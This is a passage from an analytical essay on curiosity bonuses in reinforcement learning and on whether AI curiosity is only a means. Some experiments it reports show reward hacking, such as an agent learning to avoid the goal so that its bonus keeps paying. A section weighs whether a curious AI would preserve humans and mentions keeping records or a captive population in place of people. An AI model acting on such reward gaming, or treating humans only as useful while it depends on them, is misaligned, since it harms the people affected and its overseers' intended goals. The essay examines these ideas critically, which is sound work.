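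The theorem applies to the best possible learner, but designers use bonuses because their learners fall short of that. Suppose the score of the agent that looks one pull ahead rises from 0 to 0.3 when it first tries the unknown lever, then returns to 0 at the end. With two pulls left, the agent tries that lever to gain the 0.3 and gives up 0.05 of task reward on average. On the last pull it loses the 0.3, whichever lever it chooses. An agent that planned both pulls would see that the bonuses cancel and stay with the known lever. So the guarantee covers where training can end up if it succeeds, but not every choice along the way.

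The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program repeats the same task and the designers want a good policy at the end. The score must carry over from one attempt to the next, never go down, and have an upper limit. Such a score has to level off, so for any small amount ε the designers choose, there is a point after which the score can rise by less than ε in total. From then on, if the program has settled on a policy because it maximises total reward, that policy's task reward is within ε of the best possible.

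The proof also requires all attempts to last equally long. Otherwise, the designers have to give the program the rest of the bonus when an attempt ends early. The theorem doesn't establish how long the levelling off will take, or that the program will find such a policy.

### Testing the theory

Lidayan and colleagues tested the second theorem on a row of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, worth 10 per pull. One agent had no bonus and relied on occasional random pulls. A second had a score equal to the number of different levers it had tried, which can never fall or exceed 100. A third got a bonus for variety equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls.

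Over 32 runs, the agent with the score tried more levers on average than the one with no bonus, and it still settled on the lever that gave a reward. The agent with the variety bonus kept switching between that lever and others, as its bonus encouraged it to do. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row brings a bonus of about 23 per pull, more than twice the reward from the right lever.

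They also used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on one of the hills. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to build up speed by first backing up the opposite slope. The agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches the flag, and each attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared several ways of encouraging it to climb, with ten runs of each:

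- When they paid the agent at each step for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it soon went further up the slopes. Later it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the attempt and stopped the bonus.
- When they used the current distance as an ordinary potential, the agent did not learn to avoid the flag, but it didn't learn any faster either. They suggest that it lost too much each time the car rolled back down.
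- When they used the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner and did not start avoiding it.

The greatest distance so far depends on the agent's history, not on the car's current position, so the original form of shaping could not have used it. It also reflects the agent having learned how to get that far up. The harm in the first case depended on the weight Lidayan and colleagues gave the bonus, and a smaller weight might have been safe. With the last method, the weight does not affect which policy is best in the end.

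For the first theorem, they trained an agent on many pairs of levers, with ten pulls for each pair. One lever in each pair gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. To make the agent stop exploring sooner, they used a score equal to the number of times it had pulled whichever lever rewarded it first. This sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy. When they gave the agent that score directly as a bonus, it stuck to the first lever that rewarded it, even when that was the 10% lever.

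Lidayan and colleagues also built a noisy TV into a row of eight positions. At two positions near the start, the agent could take a "watch TV" action that moved it between them at random. The only task reward was at the far end. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent watched TV and collected almost no task reward. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials, one for being in unfamiliar positions and one for the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached so far. With these, the agent reached the reward sooner than it did with no bonus. But they had decided by hand which positions counted as unfamiliar, and the positions nearest the reward counted most. The demonstration shows that the conversion can work, but not how well it would work when nobody knows which way the reward lies.

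### Which bonus for which purpose

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared bonuses in a large set of simulated environments. A program generated the environments, varying the number of places, how they were connected, and how much chance affected where an action led. The agents started with no knowledge of the layout and estimated it by counting where each action had taken them. With ten places, for example, an agent starts by assuming that an untried action has a 10% chance of leading to each one. If the action then leads to a certain place, the agent raises its estimate for that place to 55%, and to 70% if the same thing happens again.

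Each agent sought one of six bonuses. The first three were novelty, surprise and information gain. The fourth rewarded being in places where the agent's actions had many predictable outcomes. The fifth rewarded varied actions as well as unlikely results, and the sixth rewarded reaching rarely visited places and the bottlenecks that lead to isolated regions.

Gruaz and colleagues judged the agents by how soon they had seen every place, how accurately they had learned the layout, and how evenly they spread their visits. Even visits matter in a changing world, where an agent that explored everything once and then stayed in one corner would miss anything new elsewhere.

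With few exceptions, agents seeking information gain did best at finding every place and learning the layout, while agents seeking novelty spread their visits most evenly. An agent that sought both came close to the best result on all three measures in every type of environment, and was also very good at collecting task reward. The ranking of the single bonuses depended heavily on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment in advance would do better to combine the two than to use any single bonus, at least in environments like these, where the agent always knows which place it is in and can count its visits.

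## Can an agent explore well without any curiosity bonus?

Designers add curiosity bonuses because ordinary learning algorithms don't account for the value of information. They can also change the training so that gathering information leads to more task reward, for example by giving an agent the same unfamiliar task several times in a row and letting it remember what happened. What it finds out early can then help it get more reward later, so training on task reward alone may favour policies that explore.

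In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, could explore well without a curiosity bonus. They trained it with meta-reinforcement learning to estimate how much task reward each action would bring, and gave it no bonus for novelty or surprise. It learned from recordings of random actions.

In one task the agent chose among three levers, each with its own fixed odds of paying out. After every pull, the levers had a one in *n* chance of being replaced with new ones, so each set lasted *n* pulls on average. The other task was Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a small grid with holes to reach a goal and earns more for taking fewer steps. The map changed at random intervals in the same way.

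Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and an agent that knows the best actions from the start gets 1. On the levers, they compared the trained agent with two standard methods. One usually pulls the lever with the best record but sometimes pulls one at random. The other, Thompson sampling, guesses each lever's odds at random, weighting possible values by how likely they are given the evidence so far, and pulls the lever with the highest guess.

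| Average pulls per set of levers (*n*) | Best record, sometimes random | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The agent clearly learned to find good levers and stay with them. It also beat Thompson sampling, but that is less impressive than it sounds because Thompson sampling is designed for very long runs.

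In our earlier lever problem, the best choice between a certain 0.5 and a 0.3 chance of 1 depends on *n*. If there is a one in *n* chance after each pull that the levers will be replaced, the unknown lever's Gittins index is 0.30 when *n* is 1, 0.46 when it is 2, 0.56 when it is 3 and 0.93 when it is 30. An agent that cares only about payouts should therefore try the unknown lever when *n* is 3 or more, because its index is then above 0.5.

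The agent's score also depended on how much of its recent history it could see, measured in tokens, the small units in which a language model reads its input. On the levers, it scored 0.704 with 1,024 tokens, a best of 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64, and −0.052 with 32, which is no better than chance. A walk across Frozen Lake takes up more tokens than a pull of a lever, so the agent needed a longer memory there. It scored 0.670 with 1,024 tokens, 0.120 with 256, and about zero with 64. When the map changed after every walk, it scored −0.050.

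Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the agent has no memory or the task doesn't repeat, but the lever scores can't quite establish that. If new levers arrive after every pull, an agent that keeps trying different positions scores the same on average as one that always pulls the lever on the left. An agent that forgets its results could also keep trying things without scoring any higher. So we know that exploring stopped improving the score, but we would have to look at the agent's choices to know whether it stopped exploring.

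### When later reward no longer counts

Rentschler and Roberts expected a third requirement, that training must credit an action with the reward it makes possible in later episodes. They removed this credit by setting the discount factor between episodes to zero, so the agent learned to estimate only what the current pull or walk would earn. Its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but stayed about the same on the levers.

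The researchers suggest that the agent accidentally approximated Thompson sampling. At the start of a test, its choices varied a lot between trials with the same levers, and they became more consistent as it gained experience. Before each test, the researchers had filled its memory with a different series of random actions. Those differences may have randomly shifted its estimates until real evidence outweighed them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

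This probably doesn't count as seeking information. Rentschler and Roberts themselves define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", and this agent's training gave it no credit for using information later. In our lever problem, Thompson sampling tries the unknown lever 30% of the time, because that is how often it guesses that the lever pays. It does this even on the last pull, which lowers its average payout on that pull by 0.06. An agent that explores to get later payouts would always try the unknown lever with ten pulls left and never try it on the last pull.

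There may be an even simpler explanation. Suppose an agent has three levers and thinks every possible payout probability is equally likely for each, so it expects each lever to pay half the time. It pulls one and gets nothing. Its estimate for that lever drops to one in three, so it switches to another, which it still expects to pay half the time. This agent ends up trying several levers and learning a good deal about them, though it only ever wants the next payout. But as we saw, such an agent never tries the unknown lever in our problem.

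The Frozen Lake result is better evidence of information-seeking because crediting later reward made a difference there. However, Rentschler and Roberts report that the agent sometimes never found a goal, or found one early by luck and stopped looking, and that it wasted many steps walking into walls.

### Agents with several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same idea to longer tasks. They gave Qwen3-4B, another small language model, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong and tried again. Training rewarded success on any attempt, but a success on the second attempt counted for 0.6 of a success on the first, and one on the third for 0.36. The agent could therefore still earn a reward after a failed attempt if it learned enough from it to succeed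 on a later one.

They compared it with agents that trained on separate attempts, using the same total number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by it and by the best of those agents.

| Task | First attempt: separate training | First attempt: linked training | Within three: separate training | Within three: linked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
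| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (finding a product online) | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent with linked attempts did worse on the first attempt but much better on later ones, as we would expect if it gave up some immediate success for information. It scored higher overall on the measure it trained on. In MineSweeper, it averaged about 0.60 per game, against 0.54 for the other agent, if we weight a success on the second attempt by 0.6 and on the third by 0.36, and ignore the discount within each attempt.

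Some of the improvement must have another source, because Sokoban hides nothing from the player. In that game, the agent probably got better at changing a plan that had failed. The notes helped a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues let the agent keep only a record of its moves, its success rate within three attempts at Sokoban fell to 34.8%.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what agents learn in training also works in new games. Models trained on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, were tested on a maze with an unknown map and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The only reward was 1 for each completed game, over three attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters did about as well on the new games as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.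 *MAGE* (2026) bases the reward on the final attempt, so earlier attempts matter only for what the agent learns from them.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two versions of an agent to answer questions by looking up passages of text. Both received task reward, and one also got a bonus of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison isn't fair because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. Even before training, the model tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per question, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

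### What task reward can miss

Results for task reward were less encouraging in *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which put language agents into simulated households and similar environments for up to 100 steps, with no task except to find out as much as possible. The researchers listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and scored each agent by the share it found. Agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. When the researchers alternated ordinary training with sessions that rewarded this score, the agent explored more widely and also became better at its tasks.

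This is compatible with the results from linked attempts. In the standard training that Ye and colleagues criticise, each attempt stands alone, so an agent gets no reward for discovering what is in a cupboard unless the current task requires it. When attempts are linked, knowing what is in the cupboard might help on the next one. But designers can't link training to every use an agent may later have for a fact, and a separate reward for exploring covers some of the uses they didn't foresee.

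Nagel (2023) makes a similar argument about animals in *Natural curiosity*. She describes AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, as completely incurious. Its only rewards were 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These were enough because the whole board is visible and a game lasts only about 40 moves a side, so the reward comes soon. In nature, most of what matters is out of sight, and food or a mate may come only after a long series of actions. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also learned without curiosity, and it had scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training.

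Nagel thinks curiosity helps an animal learn useful things before it needs them. In one experiment she describes, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore got out within the three minutes allowed. They had explored those objects without any food reward.

The meta-trained agents don't refute her, because they all started with help that MuZero didn't have. The language models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and a model trained on text about keys doesn't need a bonus to make it try one in a door. Random actions were enough to produce the recordings for Rentschler and Roberts's agent because they sometimes reach the goal on a small grid. They would almost never succeed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so an agent would have no reward to teach it that exploring helps. *Decoupling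 Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still calls systematic exploration with sparse rewards "poorly understood", and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes novelty bonuses among the current methods for language models.

Bonuses can also fail to produce exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent settings. "Inspect" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off the display. "Play" keeps the display showing random digits and colours, whose odds the agent already knows. Inspecting is more informative because the agent could generate digits with those odds itself, but it could never be sure from silence alone that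 the alarm will never ring.

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent seeking surprising observations will always choose to play. An agent with a count-based bonus will also choose to play if it has at least 64 steps. Rewarding the total change in the agent's beliefs avoids this mistake when there are finitely many possibilities, each with nonzero probability, and later rewards count in full. An agent with only a task reward will inspect if knowing about the alarm would help with its task, and otherwise has no reason to.

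### Is curiosity dispensable?

Soares thinks that a capable AI must investigate as curious people do, but could do so by calculation, without having their drive or caring about knowledge for its own sake. The meta-trained agents support the modest part of this claim, since they explore in simple environments though nobody rewarded them for exploring. They don't show that an agent trained in this way places no value on information for its own sake. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it produced people who read about distant galaxies. Training on task reward alone might likewise produce an agent that wants to find things out even when it can't use them. Soares allows for this, since he says only that an AI need not have such a drive.

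Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that an agent is curious only if it chooses actions partly for how much they will improve its predictions, so an agent whose choices depend entirely on task reward isn't curious, however much it learns. Unlike Soares, they think researchers should build curious agents, because an agent doing open-ended research has to decide what is worth finding out when nobody has given it a task.

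A commenter on Soares's essay extends his argument. Animals have to explore because they can't copy what their parents have learned, so a kitten has to learn to pounce by playing. AI agents can share their experience or copy a trained network. In our lever problem, an agent with only one pull should take the certain 0.5. If a thousand such agents pool their results and one of them tries the unknown lever first, that agent gives up 0.2 on average, while the other 999 each gain 0.15, or about 150 in total. The information is worth far more to the group than to a single agent, but only one agent has to get it. That agent doesn't need to be curious, because it could be following an instruction or be stubbornly convinced that the unknown lever will give a reward.

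Another reader objects that Soares describes an AI already clever enough to plan its own investigations, and says little about how it got that way. Rewarding an AI for curiosity during training lets it practise on its own and improve faster, so developers may well give it a curiosity drive even if the finished AI could do without one. This applies Nagel's argument about animals to engineering. The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* support it for agents that start with no knowledge, but it is weaker for agents that start with a language model's knowledge. It is a prediction about what developers will find convenient, which Soares's argument doesn't rule out.

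An agent that explores as much as it should may still not explore as people do. In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky points out that an agent choosing among levers has good reason to try several at first, but once it is confident it has found the best one, it has no reason ever to pull another, whereas a person would get bored. Yudkowsky thinks this human dislike of repetition is part of what we value, and that an AI wouldn't acquire it merely by becoming good at balancing exploration against reward.

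### Would a curious AI keep humans around?

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find the universe more interesting with humanity in it. Others hope that a capable AI will want to keep us even if no one builds curiosity into it, reasoning that every capable AI must gather information and that humans are a rich source of it.

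The second version fails if Soares is right that an AI can gather information purely as a means to other goals. Such an AI would value studying humans only as far as the results helped with those goals. It might learn a lot about people while it depended on them, and then have little further use for the knowledge.

Musk's version avoids this objection because he proposes to make the AI curious on purpose. Soares separately replies that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. The strength of this reply depends on what the AI finds interesting, and the bonuses designers have tried so far give little reason to think it would be us. An agent that seeks surprise may prefer random noise to people. An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in anything it has learned to predict. Even if it still couldn't predict everything about us, it might learn more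 by using the same land and energy to study something else.

A defender of Musk could answer that human societies keep producing new things, and that destroying them would be irreversible. An AI that doesn't yet know which questions it will want to ask has some reason to preserve a source it could never replace. This argument from the value of information is sound, and it might be enough if preserving us took almost none of the AI's resources. But it only supports preserving the information, and detailed records or a small captive population might serve that purpose as well as eight billion people living as they choose.

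Being interested in something also doesn't imply wishing it well. Entomologists find butterflies fascinating, and many have killed them and pinned them in drawers. A curious AI would need some other reason to treat humans well, such as caring what happens to us.

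## If designers added curiosity as a means, is it only a means for the agent?

Musk wants AI to be curious so that it will find humanity worth keeping. Most designers who add an exploration bonus only want an agent to earn more task reward. Either way, people install the curiosity for what it leads to, and it is tempting to infer that the agent itself can want information only as a means. The argument has three steps:

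1. The designers added the exploration bonus only to raise the agent's task reward.
2. If designers add something to an agent only as a means, it has only instrumental standing in that agent.
3. So the agent's curiosity is instrumental.

Designers add most curiosity bonuses as a means to an end, although some also hope that the agent will pick up knowledge and skills without a particular task in mind. It is doubtful that this makes curiosity only a means for the agent, because the designers' reason for adding the bonus may differ from the agent's reason for seeking information. A bar owner might put out salted peanuts to make customers thirsty and sell more beer, but the customers don't drink to make him richer.

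The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in a definition Brunero quotes, say that someone wants one thing solely as a means to another only if she wants both. On the usual account, she must also want the first because she believes it leads to the second. Both desires and the belief must be hers. The bar owner's wish for profit can't make a customer's wish for beer instrumental, because the customer doesn't share it.

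By this standard, an agent's curiosity is instrumental only if the agent wants task reward and seeks information because it believes information will lead to that reward. The designers believed that exploring would lead to task reward, but adding a bonus doesn't give the agent that belief. In the simplest designs, the program adds the curiosity bonus to the task reward, and nothing marks either one as a means to the other.

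The lever agent with the permanent bonus is an example. Once the unknown lever turns out to give no reward beyond the bonus, the designers have no reason to want more pulls, but the agent still gets the bonus for pulling it.

So the designers' purpose doesn't settle whether curiosity is only a means for the agent. An agent's curiosity may still be instrumental for another reason, for example because the agent has learned that finding things out early brings it more task reward later.

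### Hunger, sex and the curiosity of animals

The second step gives odd results when applied to people. Hunger and sexual desire are common because ancestors who had them left more descendants. If the process that produced a desire also determined whether it was intrinsic or only a means, people would want food and sex only as means to having descendants. Yet people who use contraception want sex while trying to avoid conceiving. Most basic human desires have a similar history, so the second step would leave people with very few intrinsic desires.

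Biologists avoid the confusion by distinguishing proximate from ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why a vixen feeds her cubs describes what moves her now, such as her hormones and the sound of their cries. The ultimate explanation is that vixens that fed their cubs left more descendants. Sober and Wilson discuss both kinds of explanation in *Unto Others*, their 1998 book on unselfish behaviour, but they also use "ultimate" in a second sense, for a desire that a person doesn't have merely as a means. A father's ultimate desire may be that his child does well, while the ultimate explanation of that desire is that it helped his ancestors to reproduce.

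Sober and Wilson were arguing about psychological egoism, the view that everyone's ultimate desires are only for things for themselves. According to the London Review of Books review of *Unto Others*, they conclude that we should expect selection to favour desires for other people's welfare that depend neither on hope of repayment nor on a "warm feeling". For example, a father who fed his child only for the pleasure of it would stop on the days when it gave him none. Even if they are wrong about altruism, an egoist would be mistaken to argue that, since selection favours whatever spreads a creature's own genes, people must help others for the sake of some return. That argument infers a creature's motives from the effects for which selection favoured them.

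An animal's curiosity could still be instrumental if the animal had learned during its life that exploring leads to food, as Clark Hull's theory of drives implied. According to Barto, Singh and Lewis in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, psychologists gave this idea up because children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else they want. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) gives a similar example, the spontaneous movements that newborn babies make as if practising. Barto and colleagues accept that exploring helps animals survive and reproduce, but they think evolution built in the motive so that an animal doesn't have to discover the connection for itself.

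### Rewarding something other than success

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this situation on a computer. Their optimal-reward framework separates the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which an outsider scores its whole life. For each candidate reward function *r*, they let agents learn from *r* in a range of environments. Each agent leaves a history *h* of what it observed and did, and a fitness function *F* gives that history a score. Then

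best reward function = the *r* with the highest average *F*(*h*).

One of the candidate reward functions simply rewards fitness, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one and may do better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird couldn't detect it without standing on the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. At each step the bird received

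reward = *a* × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards actions that the bird has neglected. It is zero for an action the bird took there one step ago, and 0.9*b* for one it last took there ten steps ago. Singh and colleagues searched for the best values of *a* and *b*, averaging each result over 200 sequences of worms.

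| Reward function | Weight on eating (*a*) | Weight on neglected actions (*b*) | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. It planned its moves using a model learned from experience, which didn't account for where the bird had already looked. The bird therefore expected food in places where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward function didn't improve the model, but it led the bird to search the corridors systematically. The bird received a reward of 0.89 for taking an action it hadn't taken for ten steps, about six times the reward for eating a worm.

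Singh and colleagues judged reward functions only by how many worms the bird ate, so the reward for neglected actions got a large weight only because it led to more worms. But the bird doesn't derive this reward from the reward for eating. It starts with both rewards and plans which moves lead to them. Walking back along a corridor can be a means to a reward, because its value may depend on what comes afterwards, but the bird is rewarded directly for taking a neglected action.

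In Singh and colleagues' other experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a space with two boxes, which held no food for the first 10,000. They tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for most steps on which the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which happened just after the agent opened it. With this reward, the agent learned to run between the boxes and open them long before they held food, so it was ready when the food arrived. Learning that the boxes contained food can't be why it began opening them, since they had never held any.

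Singh and colleagues think a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Creatures that understand less, on this argument, do better if they also want intermediate things such as food and sex.

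This is a more direct problem for the second step than the comparison with hunger. An agent that already sought enough information as a means to task reward wouldn't need a bonus, so a bonus tends to be most useful to designers when the agent does not yet explore as a means to that reward. Training may change this, because the agent might learn that exploring increases task reward. Its curiosity could then be partly instrumental and partly not, like Marta's wish to read the letter before she had signed.

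### How far apart are intrinsic and extrinsic reward?

Singh and colleagues conclude that there are "no hard and fast features" that separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward in a computer program. In their view, rewards differ in how directly the rewarded activity relates to reproductive success. Sex relates to it more directly than childhood play does, but neither is reproductive success itself. They say that, in a strict sense, all of an animal's built-in rewards could count as intrinsic.

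According to Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, extrinsic motivations guide an animal towards behaviour that raises its fitness directly, and they depend on how its body is regulating itself, as thirst does. Intrinsic motivations lead the animal to acquire knowledge and skills that raise its fitness only later, and they depend on events within the brain.

Both definitions concern the effects of a motive, so we can't use either to determine what an animal wants as an end. By Baldassarre's definition, thirst is extrinsic even if a thirsty animal wants to drink for its own sake. Curiosity is intrinsic partly because it has delayed benefits, but the animal doesn't have to know or care about those benefits, so they don't show that it wants information only as a means.

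Nagel calls curiosity an intrinsic desire for knowledge and also explains it by its usefulness. She compares it to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain respond to changes in ion concentration, and thirst makes the animal drink, which keeps its whole body's fluid balance within safe limits. With curiosity, the brain registers surprise, which usually means that the animal is learning something, and the knowledge helps it survive. Her two claims are consistent because usefulness explains why animals have the desire and is not a further goal that they pursue through it.

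Her account is less secure about what curiosity is a desire for. She argues that it aims at knowledge and that surprise is only a marker for it, partly because gaining knowledge is curiosity's adaptive function. But if a desire can have survival as its function without being a desire to survive, then curiosity could have knowledge as its function and still be only a desire to be surprised.

### Ends that began as means

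Parents may be a better model for designers than evolution is, because parents have intentions. They may read to a child and praise her for reading because they want her to do well at school. Suppose this works, and at forty, with no more marks to earn, she spends her evenings reading novels. Her parents encouraged her love of reading purely as a means, but it would be strange to tell her that she is reading as a means to good marks.

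In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that people's own means can also turn into ends. A student may choose a subject because the college requires it or because it pleases his parents, and become absorbed in it for life. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. Allport was opposing psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few basic instincts. He thought the remaining bond between an adult motive and its source was "historical, not functional", like the bond between a grown tree and the seed that no longer feeds it.

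Allport's student had an instrumental reason of his own and lost it. An agent with an exploration bonus needn't go through that change, because its program can give it the bonus from the first step. The child who learns to love reading is therefore the closer comparison, though her parents were influencing somebody who could already want and enjoy things. Her case is good evidence that one person's purpose doesn't make another's desire instrumental, but it can't show that an AI agent has desires at all.

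### Purposes borrowed from the maker

A defender of the original argument can build on this difference. The philosopher John Searle distinguished the meaning thoughts have in their own right from the derived meaning of things like written words. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses its marks that way, and Searle held that the symbols in a computer likewise get their meaning from the people who program and use it. The purposes of artefacts seem to be derived in a similar way. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use it for that, and it has no purpose of its own that could differ from theirs.

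If an AI agent is an artefact of this sort, it has only the purposes its designers gave it, and they gave it curiosity for the sake of the task. Evolution, by contrast, had no purposes to pass on to animals. Designers can also lower the bonus's weight η, or set it to zero, if exploration stops helping. Taking the designers and the agent together, the curiosity lasts only as long as it serves the task, as an instrumental desire should.

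Daniel Dennett replied to Searle in a 1987 essay by imagining a person who wants to live to see the 25th century. The person is frozen inside a robot that must find its own energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. If derived purposes can't belong to the thing that has them, the robot has no purposes of its own, however cleverly it looks after itself. But Dennett, borrowing an idea from Richard Dawkins, argued that people are related to their genes much as the robot is to the person inside it. He concluded that human purposes are also derived, and are no less real for it.

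Searle could answer that genes want nothing and so have no purposes to pass on, which would defeat the comparison. But it wouldn't show that the agent's curiosity is instrumental. If every purpose in the agent really belongs to somebody else, the agent doesn't want task reward, so it doesn't want information as a means to that reward. Searle's view would instead imply that the agent has no desires of its own.

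The defender might instead say that the agent does have desires, and that the designers' purposes decide which are means and which are ends. Suppose two laboratories run the same program with the same random numbers and end up with identical agents, but one laboratory wanted high scores and the other wanted a curious agent. On this view, the first agent would want information as a means and the second would want it as an end, although they would do the same thing in every situation and from the same internal causes. The defender can accept that, since a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. But then the difference between the two desires would not help explain or predict what either agent does. It seems better to say that the laboratories had different purposes for the bonus than that the agents have different desires.

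Retuning curiosity is like giving a patient a drug to increase his appetite and stopping it once he has regained enough weight. The doctor adjusts the hunger to suit the patient's health, but at dinner the patient may eat just because he is hungry. Retuning would matter more if the agent did it, for example by raising or lowering its own bonus depending on whether exploring had brought it task reward. In the experiment with the bird, only Singh and colleagues' search adjusted the weights. Someone who regards the search and the bird as a single system can fairly call curiosity a means within that system, but it doesn't follow that curiosity is a means for the bird.

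### The dependence test

If history can't decide the question, we have to look at what the agent's curiosity depends on now. As with Marta's letter, a merely instrumental desire should lapse when the agent learns that what it wants no longer serves its end. To apply this dependence test, an experimenter names the end that curiosity supposedly serves, lets the agent learn that information has stopped helping with it, and watches whether the agent keeps seeking information.

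Suppose a household robot with an exploration bonus keeps looking in cupboards, and its designers believe it is looking for things it will need for its tasks. To test this, they start leaving everything it needs on the table and give it time to learn this. They also keep putting unfamiliar objects in the cupboards, because otherwise the robot might lose interest merely because it had seen everything. If it then stops looking, this is good evidence that its curiosity depended on being useful. If it looks less often but doesn't stop, usefulness was probably only part of the reason.

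Psychologists have run similar tests on animals. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run along an alley for food. When she tested some of them after they had eaten, they immediately ran more slowly, so the running depended partly on their hunger. Nagel describes octopuses that explored food more when they were hungry but handled plastic toys equally often whether they were hungry or not, so hunger doesn't seem to have been their reason for playing with the toys. Singh and colleagues mention that a signal an animal has come to like because it predicts food loses its appeal unless food still follows it at least sometimes, while the opportunity to explore stays attractive without any such pairing.

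Nagel reports that rats deprived of food for a day will explore fresh bedding before they eat from a bowl in plain view. This counts against the idea that animals explore only as a means to food. The rats might want to know what is in the bedding for its own sake, or they might be exploring for another end, such as checking that the bedding is safe.

The answer should depend on the kind of bonus. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that ordinary potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different value estimates at the start. Experience gradually corrects those estimates, and the bonus stops influencing the agent. The agent's attraction to certain states therefore behaves much like an instrumental desire that rests on a mistaken belief, as when someone visits a new restaurant because she expects the food to be good and stops going when it isn't. By contrast, the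 bird's reward for neglected actions doesn't tend to wear off, even if there are no more worms to find.

When an agent's curiosity persists, the experimenter has to check that the agent has learned about the change. An agent that keeps watching a noisy TV after its task reward stops coming may never have found out what it is missing. Nagel explains that an agent acting from habit has to experience a new situation several times before it adjusts, whereas one that plans with a model of its surroundings can adjust in advance. A short delay before an agent adjusts may therefore only show that it learns slowly.

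If the agent keeps seeking information after learning that it no longer serves the end in question, the agent doesn't want information merely as a means to that end. But it may not want information at all. Allport's article describes several animals that kept up a behaviour after its original cause had gone. Rats that learned a habit when hungry would often perform it after eating their fill. Other rats cleaned themselves when a researcher put an irritating solution on their ears. A month after the experiment began, they were still making many more cleaning movements than untreated rats, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Certain molluscs that burrow and reappear with the tides keep to the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides, and we don't have to suppose that they want to burrow as an end.

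A trained AI agent could be in the same position. After training ends, it may keep exploring just because its policy no longer changes. The dependence test could then rule out an instrumental desire for task reward without showing whether the agent has an intrinsic desire for information or only a policy that makes it explore.

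## Is a reward bonus a desire at all?

We need to know what a desire is before we can tell an intrinsic desire for information from a policy that merely makes an agent explore. Philosophers disagree about that, and on one theory an exploration bonus looks very much like an intrinsic desire.

### Desire as whatever drives learning

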